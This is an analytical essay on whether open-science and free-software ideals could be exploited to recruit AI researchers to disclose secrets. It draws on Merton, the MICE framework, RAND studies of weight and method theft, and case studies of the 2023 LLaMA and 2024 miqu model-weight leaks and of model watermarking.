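# Open-science and open-source ideals as a means of recruiting AI researchers

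## What is meant by open AI research, a leak and ideological recruitment

Open AI research is the practice of publishing AI models, and the techniques behind them, so that outsiders can use, check and improve them. For a long time much of the field worked this way. Google researchers, for example, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. The leading companies now keep much of what they learn secret, but many of their researchers still think such knowledge should be public. Someone who wants the secrets might try to use that belief by making an *openness appeal*, a request for restricted information justified by saying that knowledge should be shared. The question is whether an intelligence service, or anyone else, can use such appeals to get researchers to disclose what their employers keep secret.

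### Weights, methods and degrees of openness

A trained model consists largely of its *weights*, a very long list of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it, provided they have computing power and know the model's architecture (its structure before training), which they may be able to work out from the weights. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, studied how to protect weights from theft and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of the computing power needed to run a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

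*Methods* are the techniques and know-how used to build and train models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them algorithmic insights. Some concern training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others come afterwards, like reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its job. A stolen weights file gives the thief one model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. According to research cited in the study, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and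 2023.

Developers can be open to different degrees. With an *open-weight model*, anyone may download the weights, even if the developer keeps the code and training data private. *Open-source AI*, in the strict sense, requires enough code, information about the data and legal rights for other people to study, change and share the model. RAND notes, however, that people often call any public release of a model "open-sourcing" it. With *gated access*, the developer gives the weights, or early use of a model, only to people it has approved, under terms that forbid them to pass anything on.

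A central worry in *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 study by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. Once people have the file, they can copy it indefinitely and retrain the model until its safeguards stop working. The study also says that companies release weights for mixed reasons. Some may believe in open science, but a free model can also raise demand for a company's other products. A company's release policy is therefore weak evidence of what its staff believe.

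### Where the belief in openness comes from

The belief is older than the AI industry, and it draws on two traditions that differ a good deal in what they permit.

One is the ethos of science, which the American sociologist Robert Merton described in a famous essay, *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). It sets out four norms that scientists learn by precept and example and enforce on one another. He called one of them "communism", meaning common ownership. Because scientists build on the work of colleagues and predecessors, their findings belong to the community, and a discoverer keeps only the credit. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". His example was Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Aldous Huxley found him selfish and anti-social for it, even though Cavendish gained nothing by his silence.

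That leaves very little room for secrets. Merton saw that the norm clashed with patents and with the treatment of technology as private property. He recorded that some scientists, including Einstein, took out patents to keep their work available to the public, while others concluded that the answer was socialism. Scientists have never kept strictly to the norm. *Counter Norms*, a lecture by Mallick on the sociology of science, describes an opposite rule that they also follow, which is to guard their newest findings until they have secured priority in publishing, patenting or applying them, so a scientist can keep a secret for a while without much guilt.

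Merton wrote about what scientists expect of each other, and he warned against confusing an institution's norms with the motives of the people in it. His essay therefore can't be used to estimate how many scientists would break a rule for the sake of openness, but it does show which shared expectations an appeal to openness can draw on. Another of his norms, universalism, makes a scientist's nationality irrelevant to whether a claim is true, and Merton noted that war forces scientists to choose between this norm and loyalty to their country. He was writing about how claims are judged, but a scientist could easily extend the norm to sharing results and conclude that a colleague abroad has as much right to a result as a colleague down the corridor.

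The other tradition comes from programmers, and partly from an AI laboratory. Hackers, in the old sense, were people who enjoyed writing and improving software. According to the GNU Project's history, those at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Lab gladly gave their programs to people at other universities and companies who wanted them. One of these hackers, Richard Stallman, left as that custom gave way to licences and confidentiality, and he founded the GNU Project to build a free operating system. His *GNU Manifesto* explains that he could not in good conscience sign a nondisclosure agreement, and that he resigned so that MIT would have no legal excuse to stop him from giving GNU away.

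Free software, as the GNU Project defines it, gives its users the freedom to run a program, to study and change its source code, to pass on exact copies and to distribute modified ones. These rights belong to people who already have a copy. The GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* says that someone who writes a program and uses it privately wrongs nobody, though they miss a chance to do good, and that nobody has a duty to offer a stranger a copy.

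The free-software movement thus allows more secrecy than its radical reputation suggests. A company that trains a model and runs it only for its own staff does nothing wrong by the movement's standard. Stallman's own conduct is consistent with this, since he refused to promise secrecy and walked out rather than making the promise and then breaking it. Anyone who asks an employee for unreleased weights in the name of free software is asking for more than the movement does. Merton's norm supports such a request better, because it condemns withholding the discovery at all.

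### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

Intelligence services recruit people who have access to secrets. The officer who directs such a source is called the *handler*. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reports that the average CIA officer would explain why people agree to spy in four words: money, ideology, compromise and ego, or MICE. Compromise here means coercion, typically blackmail. Ego includes the desire for praise and for revenge on an employer. Officers think of money first, with some reason. Burkett cites a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989, most of whom gave money as their only or main motive.

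Burkett explains ideology through cases. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba without a salary for more than 16 years. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer whom some expected to head his service, worked for the Soviet Union for decades without pay. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, spied for the Americans and the British in return only for a promise that they would look after him if he defected to the West. Montes and Philby both won repeated promotions in the agencies they were betraying. Counterintelligence officers fear ideological agents much more than those who want money.

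All three took sides between states or political systems. The belief that model weights should be public differs because it does not involve allegiance to a country. It would still count as ideology in the officers' scheme if somebody handed over secrets because of it, but none of Burkett's ideological spies acted on such a belief, and one cannot assume that it is as powerful a motive.

Burkett argues that the scheme is too crude. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer facing bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to make a single sale of information for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who dealt with him, paid him and then talked about how to keep him safe from exposure. Ames then wrote down the names of virtually every source the CIA had inside the Soviet Union. Money explains why he came to the embassy but not why he gave up those names. Pyotr Popov,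 a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the Americans in the 1950s to support a wife and a mistress. In Burkett's view, he also spied because his handler reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Even Penkovsky, a stock example of an ideological spy, felt that his superiors had unfairly denied him a promotion.

This makes openness hard to isolate as a motive. A researcher who passes on a method and explains that science has no borders may mean it, and may also be angry with a manager or short of money. The researcher may even invoke the principle only afterwards, because it sounds better than the other reasons. But a belief that would never make anyone a spy by itself could still persuade someone who already had a grievance. Burkett describes how small early agreements can grow into recruitment, because people like to stay consistent with what they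 have said and done. One of his examples is an agreement to "share data" for the good of two countries, which is close to an openness appeal.

### Publication, leaks and covert transfers

People use "sharing" for acts that have little in common. In *authorised publication*, the organisation that owns the weights or the method decides to make them public. A *leak* is an unauthorised disclosure to the public. A *covert transfer* is an unauthorised disclosure made secretly to a chosen recipient, such as a rival company or a state. Authorisation depends on having permission to pass the material on, not just to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, treat an employee who is entitled to work with a method as acting without authorisation if they give it to an outsider who is not.

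Vocabulary from personnel security helps to distinguish the unauthorised acts. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies what security officers know about untrustworthy employees to AI systems. It begins by distinguishing human insiders by how deliberately they act, how far an outsider directs them, how well they conceal what they do, when they turn, and how much access they have. A leaker may act deliberately and entirely alone. Leakers can hide their names but not the disclosure, because the public receives it. A source who makes a covert transfer has to hide the disclosure as well, and someone else often decides what to take.

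Owners of secrets tend to find out about leaks, but a successful covert transfer may never be discovered. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations regularly underestimate insider activity because they treat a lack of evidence for it as evidence that it is not happening. Any comparison of known cases will also over-represent leaks and spies who made mistakes.

Whatever else is wrong with a leak, it puts the knowledge into common ownership, as Merton's norm requires. A covert transfer keeps the knowledge secret and adds one more party to those who hold it. It also gives the source no public credit, which is the one reward that Merton's norm allows. A sincere believer in openness therefore has a reason to leak that is not a reason to spy, and an intelligence service that appeals to openness has to obscure that difference.

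*Elicitation* means drawing out information through ordinary-seeming conversation, without the speaker realising what it is for. The speaker has not decided to disclose anything restricted and may believe the exchange is normal professional talk, but the listener still obtains the information privately. On Martin and Mercer's scale, the speaker is an insider with very little intention. Elicitation may be the most important case for AI research because of the nature of the field's methods.

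### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. RAND argued in 2024 that this size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, and that most people who use the weights in their work never need to read the whole file. A company can keep the weights on a few well-guarded servers, but it cannot do the same with a method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a single training recipe may exist at once in code, in internal documents and in its developers' memories, so that securing any one of these leaves the others exposed. Many employees need the recipe to do their jobs. When they leave, they take the knowledge with them and may not realise that it is proprietary.

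Some methods are harder to leak than others. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much to pass on in conversation. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. Some of the most important ideas are compact. Experts told them that an idea like the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets a model weigh the parts of a text against each other, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

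The field's culture of open discussion makes this worse. AI researchers see a technical question from a stranger at a conference as normal and welcome, and they may not know which details their employer wants to protect and which it would be glad to publish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that people in such a culture may be more susceptible to requests that look like legitimate professional interest. They mainly recommend limiting how many employees know any one method in full.

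The evidence for this comes from a two-day workshop on the theft of methods that RAND held in San Francisco in May 2025, along with interviews and a literature search. Twenty experts took part in the workshop, ten in person and ten by sending in their assessments. They judged how feasible each route to a company's methods would be for attackers ranging from amateurs to the best-resourced state services. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for real cases. They identified 44 "attack vectors", or ways in, of which 38 came from the earlier work on weights and six were new, including elicitation and former employees.

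The workshop participants consistently named human intelligence, meaning the collection of secrets through people, as the highest-priority threat. Much of the worry was about employees who accidentally reveal secrets in conversation or in a conference talk. Ideology gets far less attention. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention "ideological employees serving a cause" among the people an adversary might work with when they describe bribes and cooperation. The ideological recruit they cite is Montes, whose cause had nothing to do with open science. They also say that former employees might share what they know for ideological reasons. The study therefore gives real support to the idea that open habits make researchers less guarded, but almost none to the stronger idea that a belief in openness can turn a researcher into a knowing source.

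These findings rest on expert judgement rather than a count of incidents. Only three of the twenty participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks, and only one in AI research, so another panel might well have ranked the threats differently. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study of AI model weights generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but they differed widely on how feasible human intelligence attacks were.

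## The LLaMA leak of 2023

In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a set of language models from Meta, leaked online about a week after Meta announced the models. This was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The leaker did not need to break into Meta's computers, because Meta was already sending the files to researchers who applied for them. No known evidence ties the leak to an intelligence service. The case suggests what a belief in openness can lead people to do even when nobody is trying to exploit it, although the evidence that this belief motivated them is much stronger for the people who copied the files than for the person who leaked them.

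### Access by application

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, of roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described the release as part of a "commitment to open science" and argued that researchers without much computing power needed smaller models to study. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the same day that the company was "committed to this open model of research", as Fortune (2023) reported.

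The licence allowed only noncommercial research, and Meta decided case by case which academics, officials, civil-society groups and industry laboratories could have the weights. Successful applicants received a download link. Some people resented this selection process from the start. The Guardian's *TechScape* (2023) mentions accusations that Meta favoured Western applicants, and 80 Level reported that industry researchers and well-known enthusiasts had complained of being refused for no apparent reason.

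They had good reason to want the files. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks despite being less than a tenth of its size, and that it could run on a single graphics processor. The paper also described much of the training method, which used public data, but Meta restricted access to the trained weights, which had been expensive to produce.

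Restricted access of this kind becomes less secure with each person admitted. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a RAND researcher calculates the risk from a company's own staff. If 50 employees can copy the weights and the company is 98% sure of each one, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With 1,000 outside recipients, each 99.9% certain to respect the terms, the chance is about 37%. Both calculations assume that people decide independently, and the percentages are only illustrations. Meta had shared an earlier model, OPT-175B, on request in 2022, and no leak of it became known. But OPT-175B was far harder to run, so fewer people had any use for an illicit copy.

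### From 4chan to Meta's own GitHub page

On Friday 3 March someone posted a link to the LLaMA files on 4chan, a message board where people usually post anonymously. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, but CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* and most other accounts date it to Friday.

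The link led to a *torrent*, which people download using BitTorrent. BitTorrent splits a file into small pieces, and the people who download the pieces also pass them on to one another. A torrent carries a digital fingerprint of each piece, so a downloader's software can check that a piece from a stranger is genuine. There is no central copy for the owner to delete. Coding Horror's *Everybody Loves BitTorrent* explains that the system only needs somebody with a complete copy to be connected.

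The files held the weights of all four models, about 235 billion bytes in total, as expected for some 118 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. LLaMA only continued whatever text a user gave it, and turning it into something like ChatGPT took further training. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that several researchers who had downloaded the files thought them genuine. One of them, Matthew Di Ferrante, had compared the leaked files with Meta's official version and found that they matched.

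Soon afterwards the link appeared on Meta's page on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Somebody had filed a *pull request*, a proposed edit that the owner of a project can accept or reject. It suggested adding the torrent link to the instructions, next to the application form, to save Meta's bandwidth. Anyone can file a pull request on a public project, so this doesn't show that Meta approved. The Guardian took it for a cheeky joke, but people who came to the page to apply for the weights could now find a way to get them without applying.

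Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, then made the files much easier to get. In an interview with The Verge, which he later published in full, he said that his torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours. He looked through the partial download and found a working link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant, which let him download the weights directly from Meta many times faster. He told his followers on Twitter, and Meta disabled the link within about two hours. Presser spent 90 minutes copying the files to a commercial storage service and changed his download script to point there. He assumed that thousands of people used it.

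The size of the files did little to protect LLaMA, although RAND counts it as a safeguard for the weights of leading models. Presser's script downloaded all four models in 98 minutes, and Meta expected approved people to download them anyway. Meta could close its own link and ask websites to remove their copies, but anyone who already had the files could start distributing them again.

### Who leaked the files, and why

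Little is known about the leaker. Analytics India Magazine identifies the 4chan poster only by a username, "llamanon", and says the post appeared in a thread where people tried out role-playing chatbots. The best clue is the personal download link, which suggests that the leaker was an approved applicant or got the files from one. Al-Sibai, in *Loose Lips*, also thought an approved recipient was the most likely source. Presser doubted that a Meta employee was responsible and said that Meta could probably trace the leaker by matching the link against its records. Meta refused to discuss the leak's origin with The Verge, and it has not publicly named anyone.

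The leaker's motive is unknown. The leaker may have believed that the weights belonged to everybody. The setting suggests a simpler motive: somebody wanted a better chatbot to play with and wanted to share it with others on the thread. The leaker may instead have resented Meta's selection process. The pull request looks like a dig at that process, and 80 Level treated its author and the leaker as the same person, but no published evidence shows that they were. Leaving a traceable link in the files looks careless and suggests little planning.

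Presser's motives are much better documented, because he wrote them down at the time. He felt it was important, "as a research scientist", for individual hackers to have the tools that professionals had, which is the ethos of the MIT hackers applied to model weights. He was also impatient with the slow torrent, found the idea of pulling off the copy too enticing to resist, and was pleased when his announcement went viral. He accepted a limit to his principle when he was asked, in effect, whether he would want random people experimenting with nuclear weapons at home. He answered that he would not, but that AI had not reached that point.

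Presser used Meta's own language to justify himself. He acknowledged that knowingly using somebody else's private link might be illegal, but he reckoned that Meta would damage its reputation among researchers if it pursued people for using what it advertised as "open source". The licence was in fact much more restrictive than that description suggested. When a company describes restricted access as open science, it makes it easier for people to believe that bypassing the restrictions serves the company's real values.

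Still, downloading a leaked file is a much smaller step than leaking it. The leaker, if an approved applicant, broke terms that came with the weights. Presser and the other downloaders had not accepted those terms from Meta, and the weights were already public when they copied them, though trade-secret and copyright law may still apply to the downloaders. One person's breach was enough to make thousands of downloads possible. The downloads therefore show a large demand for open weights, but not that thousands of people would betray an employer to supply them.

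Some supporters of open research were unhappy about the leak. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that had released its own language models, told The Verge that ignoring the terms on which people share technology would create a more adversarial relationship and make later releases harder. Supporters of openness can thus object to leaks on practical grounds, because a leak punishes the company that shared the most. OpenAI did not face this risk with GPT-3 because it had not shared the model's weights with outside researchers.

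### Meta's response and the senators' questions

Meta did not deny the leak or change its release strategy. In a statement to Vice, it conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but said that the strategy balanced responsibility and openness, and that it would keep sharing models with researchers.

Meta also sent takedown requests. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, posted one that GitHub had received about a user's copy and warned people against uploading the weights. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a fuller notice through an outside firm, targeting Presser's download script and asserting that unauthorised distribution infringed its rights. GitHub disabled Presser's project and the copies that other users had made of it, 403 repositories in all. This made the weights harder to find but did not remove them from circulation.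 Users soon planned around such notices. On a Hugging Face page for a model based on LLaMA, edmundronald posted *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, and the replies mentioned torrents as protection against a takedown by Meta.

Some people suspected that Meta had wanted the leak. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* pointed out that the pull request with the torrent link had stayed up for days and asked whether the leak was a publicity stunt. The takedown notices are evidence against this, but not conclusive, since a company can routinely defend its rights while privately welcoming the attention. No direct evidence for a stunt has emerged, and carelessness about a model that Meta was giving away to researchers would explain the same facts.

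Two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, took the carelessness seriously. They led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), and on 6 June they wrote to Zuckerberg with nine questions, to be answered by 15 June. They wanted to know:

- what risk assessments Meta had made before the release, and whom it had consulted;
- how many researchers it had approved, and by what criteria;
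- what safeguards it had put in place against public distribution;
- whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers, without ever holding the weights;
- what it had changed since.

In their letter, the senators put "leak" in quotation marks. They thought the protections were so weak that Meta should have known the model would spread. They granted that open models could help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field, but they thought companies could correct and control centralised models more effectively, at least for now. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message posing as somebody's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

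The fourth of those questions is the most relevant to recruitment. Someone who can only send queries to a model has no weights to pass on, however strongly they believe in sharing. But they also can't examine the model's internals or retrain it freely, and allowing outsiders to do such work was one of Meta's main reasons for sharing LLaMA.

### What people built on LLaMA

Developers got the smaller models running over the first weekend on a single consumer graphics card and even an ordinary desktop processor, according to Analytics India Magazine. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on personal computers. It relied on *quantisation*, which means storing each weight less precisely. A model stored at four bits per weight instead of sixteen takes up about a quarter of the space. In early April the programmer who writes as justine (2023)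 described a change that made llama.cpp load models faster. The program contained no weights, and justine told new users to request them from Meta.

Other groups retrained the models to follow instructions. Stanford researchers announced Alpaca on 13 March. They made it by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. They soon took down the public demonstration because of its false answers and running costs. Vicuna, from a group of university researchers called LMSYS, followed on 30 March. Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs* credits this work with making training much faster and producing models small enough to run on a laptop.

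It is harder to judge how much of that was due to the leak. Meta had invited university researchers to apply for access, so Alpaca and Vicuna might well have appeared anyway. The leak mattered more for hobbyists and for the size of the audience for their tools. A tool for running LLaMA at home is worth writing and improving for free if many people have the model, and far fewer would have had it through Meta's application process alone.

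The harms people feared were slower to appear. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish had predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. By June the senators could cite people who had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, but their examples of serious crime involved other models.

### Did the leak cause the release of Llama 2?

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2. Almost anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights and use them commercially. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and the terms banned certain uses, so Llama 2 was an open-weight model but not strictly open-source AI. Its terms were still much more permissive than LLaMA's, and many users of open models have concluded that the leak pushed Meta into the change.

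The leak showed Meta what outside developers would do with its models, and much of their work, such as llama.cpp, could carry over to a successor with a similar design. It also showed that restricting access to the weights would probably fail. If they were going to get out anyway, Meta could at least release them under its own licence and take the credit.

Meta was already leaning towards openness before the leak, when Zuckerberg published his "open model of research" post and the company released OPT. It also had a commercial motive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival AI company Anthropic, wrote on the Monday after the leak that Facebook was trying to set itself apart by occupying an "open access" niche, CyberScoop reported. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. City AM's *Meta's Llama* later interpreted the policy as a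 way to attract talent and catch up with OpenAI and Google. When Meta announced Llama 2, it pointed to more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model, and Vox reported Zuckerberg's argument that open software is safer because more people can find its faults.

None of this shows what Meta's executives were thinking. Companies often give incomplete public reasons for their decisions, and they have little incentive to say that a leak changed their minds. Perhaps most importantly, Llama 2 was a new model whose weights had not leaked, so Meta could have kept it closed, as rivals did with their models in 2023. Meta already had reasons to want an open release, and the leak probably made one seem more useful and gave it fewer drawbacks. The leak may have affected the timing or the terms, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the release.

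Meta was already becoming more open when the LLaMA weights leaked, so the leak at best encouraged a change that was under way. This matters for anyone tempted to leak weights on principle, because the case does not show that one person can make a whole company more open.

### Llama 3.1 and Meta's later releases

In January 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly", as GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* reported. By then a leak of Llama could do little more than spoil a launch. On 22 July 2024 users of 4chan and Reddit shared a torrent that appeared to hold the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters. Meta published the weights itself the next day, so the leaker can't have been trying to free a model that the company meant to keep. If the files were genuine, the leak gave the public access about a day early.

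Meta's commitment later weakened. In April 2026 its new Superintelligence Labs launched a model called Muse Spark without releasing the weights. On 10 August Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. The same day, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows people to modify and redistribute the model. On 15 October it released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model under its own licence, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

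Meta's reasons for openness had also changed. In 2023 the company talked mainly about open science, but in 2026 Zuckerberg warned against a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026) and presented American open models as an answer to Chinese ones (Fortune, 2026). This national framing fits poorly with Merton's universalism, in which a scientist's nationality is irrelevant. A Meta researcher could fully accept the company's case for openness and still see no reason to give anything to a foreign state.

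### What a state could gain without recruiting anyone

Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, so a foreign military can obtain them without a source inside the company. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions on military subjects. Their June 2024 paper had six authors from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker with military ties, on using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming from aircraft.

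It is unclear whether the 2023 leak had anything to do with ChatBIT. Reuters described the base model as an earlier Llama with 13 billion parameters, and both LLaMA and Llama 2 came in that size. If it was Llama 2, the researchers could have used the weights Meta had published. If it was the original LLaMA, they could have downloaded it from the torrent or one of the many copies online, or possibly got it from an approved applicant. The jamming paper used Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, so its researchers did not need a leak. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce this.

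The papers are also weak evidence of a military advantage. The ChatBIT team trained its model further on only about 100,000 military dialogue records, and Meta's head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, doubted that so little data could add much. A published paper also doesn't show that an army uses the work it describes.

The leak seems to have been worth little to any state. At most, it let a service that could not pass Meta's vetting use LLaMA for four and a half months before Meta gave away a better model. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) describes Chinese companies as leading in open-weight models, with systems that rival the best American ones, so Chinese institutions can now start from a domestic model. The secrets that would still justify recruiting somebody are those that companies have kept closed, such as the weights of their strongest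 models and the unpublished methods behind them.

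## The miqu leak of 2024

In late January 2024 an anonymous account published a language model called miqu-1-70b. It turned out to be an unreleased model from Mistral AI, a Paris company known for its open-weight models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access, and no known evidence links the leak to a state. As with LLaMA, the weights leaked through an outsider the developer had trusted. This time people using the leaked files argued in public about whether the files should stay online. Their arguments are evidence of how people justify a leak from a company they admire, but not of why the leaker acted. Ten months later, artists testing OpenAI's video generator Sora gave the public access to it and published their reasons.

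### From an anonymous upload to a confirmation

VentureBeat reported that a user called Miqu Dev put the files on Hugging Face on or about 28 January. Somebody, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan that day. The model's description page, *miqu 70b*, gave almost no explanation. It called the model the "first model in the potential series", listed a few settings and told users to write prompts in Mistral's format.

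Users took that format as a clue. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". Some people suspected a rogue employee or customer, and others thought that Mistral had leaked the model itself. That was plausible, because the company liked to release models without explanation. In December 2023 it had announced its Mixtral model by tweeting a torrent link with no comment, as the programmer Simon Willison described.

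The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu matched or beat Mixtral in most of users' first tests, and that only GPT-4 beat it on one benchmark. However, a converted copy published by a user called 152334H as *miqu-1-70b-sf* scored about 75% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. One commenter on Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* had tried miqu and found that it was average for its size and refused too many requests.

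On 31 January Mensch confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral has not published its terms with that customer, but Mensch's word "leaked" implies that the employee had no permission to share the files. He named neither the employee nor the customer, and his statement is the only known evidence about who the leaker was.

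### An old model built on Llama 2

Mensch explained that Mistral had wanted to start working with a few selected customers quickly, so it retrained Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had the use of its whole computing cluster. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2, which had already learned a great deal about language, so Mistral did not have to train a model from scratch. The training ended on the day in September 2023 when Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B. The leaked model was therefore about four months old, and Mensch told people to "stay tuned" for better ones.

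*Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint*, a digest of online discussions, identified miqu as an early version of Mistral Medium, which the company sold only as an online service. Mensch's statement did not mention Mistral Medium.

The uploader published a quantised file with roughly five bits per weight. That cut the model from about 138 GB to less than 50 GB, so hobbyists could run it on far cheaper hardware. It's unclear whether Mistral supplied the compressed file or the leaker made it.

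Quantisation discards detail that nobody can recover from the compressed file alone. When 152334H converted the weights back to a sixteen-bit format, the result behaved roughly, but not exactly, like the leaked file. The conversion was still useful because common tools for modifying models worked with that format. By April 2025, Hugging Face listed 25 retrained versions of 152334H's copy and 50 merges, which are models made by combining layers or weights from existing ones.

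These users could run miqu and alter it, but the leaked files didn't contain Mistral's training data or the code that had processed it. A customer's employee usually can't leak such things, because the customer never receives them. Mistral lost less than it would have if one of its own researchers had passed on its methods.

### What a watermark can prove

A model watermark is a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its model later. One kind is stored in the model's weights. As *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the developer selects certain weights by a secret procedure and adjusts them to encode a string of ones and zeros. To check a suspect file, the developer repeats the procedure and reads the string. If the string is 32 bits long and an unrelated model has an independent 50% chance of matching each bit, the chance of an accidental full match is one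 in 2^32, or about one in 4.3 billion.

The other common kind of mark is in the model's behaviour. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes how a developer can train a model on secret pairs of triggers and responses. If a model later answers a trigger with the matching response, the developer has evidence of where it came from, even without seeing the weights. People can weaken this kind of mark by filtering out the responses, retraining the model or merging it with another.

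Either kind can show that a model is the developer's, but to show which customer leaked it, the developer has to give each customer a differently marked copy. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, built a scheme at the electronics company Lenovo that gives every user a separate key. In tests on three open-weight models, the marks held up well against quantisation and retraining, and they survived collusion, in which several users compare their copies to find and erase the differences. Researchers are still developing such schemes for newer designs, as in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026).

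Even a perfect match identifies only the customer whose copy leaked. The mark cannot show which of the customer's employees leaked the file, or whether a hacker stole it from the customer's network. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had marked each customer's copy differently, or how it concluded that an employee was responsible. It may have had access logs or a confession, or it may have been guessing.

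Outsiders had much weaker evidence before he spoke. They could compare miqu's test scores and prompt format with those of Mistral's models, but similar behaviour can have innocent causes, such as shared training data. Some users wondered whether miqu was an amateur's retraining of Llama 2 or a model trained on another model's answers. *DistDNA* (2026), a paper on identifying models from their answers, warns that similar answers alone do not prove that anyone copied the weights, and that a false accusation can do harm.

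The watermark did not stop the leak. It could have deterred the employee only if they had known about it and expected Mistral to act on it.

### Should Hugging Face have removed it?

After Mensch's confirmation, a user filed a report titled *Ethical issue(s)* on the model's page. The user argued that Hugging Face should take the model down unless the uploader explained its origin within a set time. They also said that Mistral deserved respect for how much it had given the open-source community, and that leaving the model up would set a dangerous precedent and discourage organisations from publishing on Hugging Face.

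Most of those who replied wanted to keep it. Some promised to re-upload the files or share them by torrent. One pointed out that Mistral did not seem to mind and asked Hugging Face to check with the company before deleting anything. The longest reply presented the leak as a victory for open access to knowledge and for the "democratization of ai". Its author argued that companies should not keep such important technology to themselves, and that many people would learn by taking the model apart. The author acknowledged legitimate worries about copyright, security and ethics, but thought it was too late to do anything because the model had already leaked.

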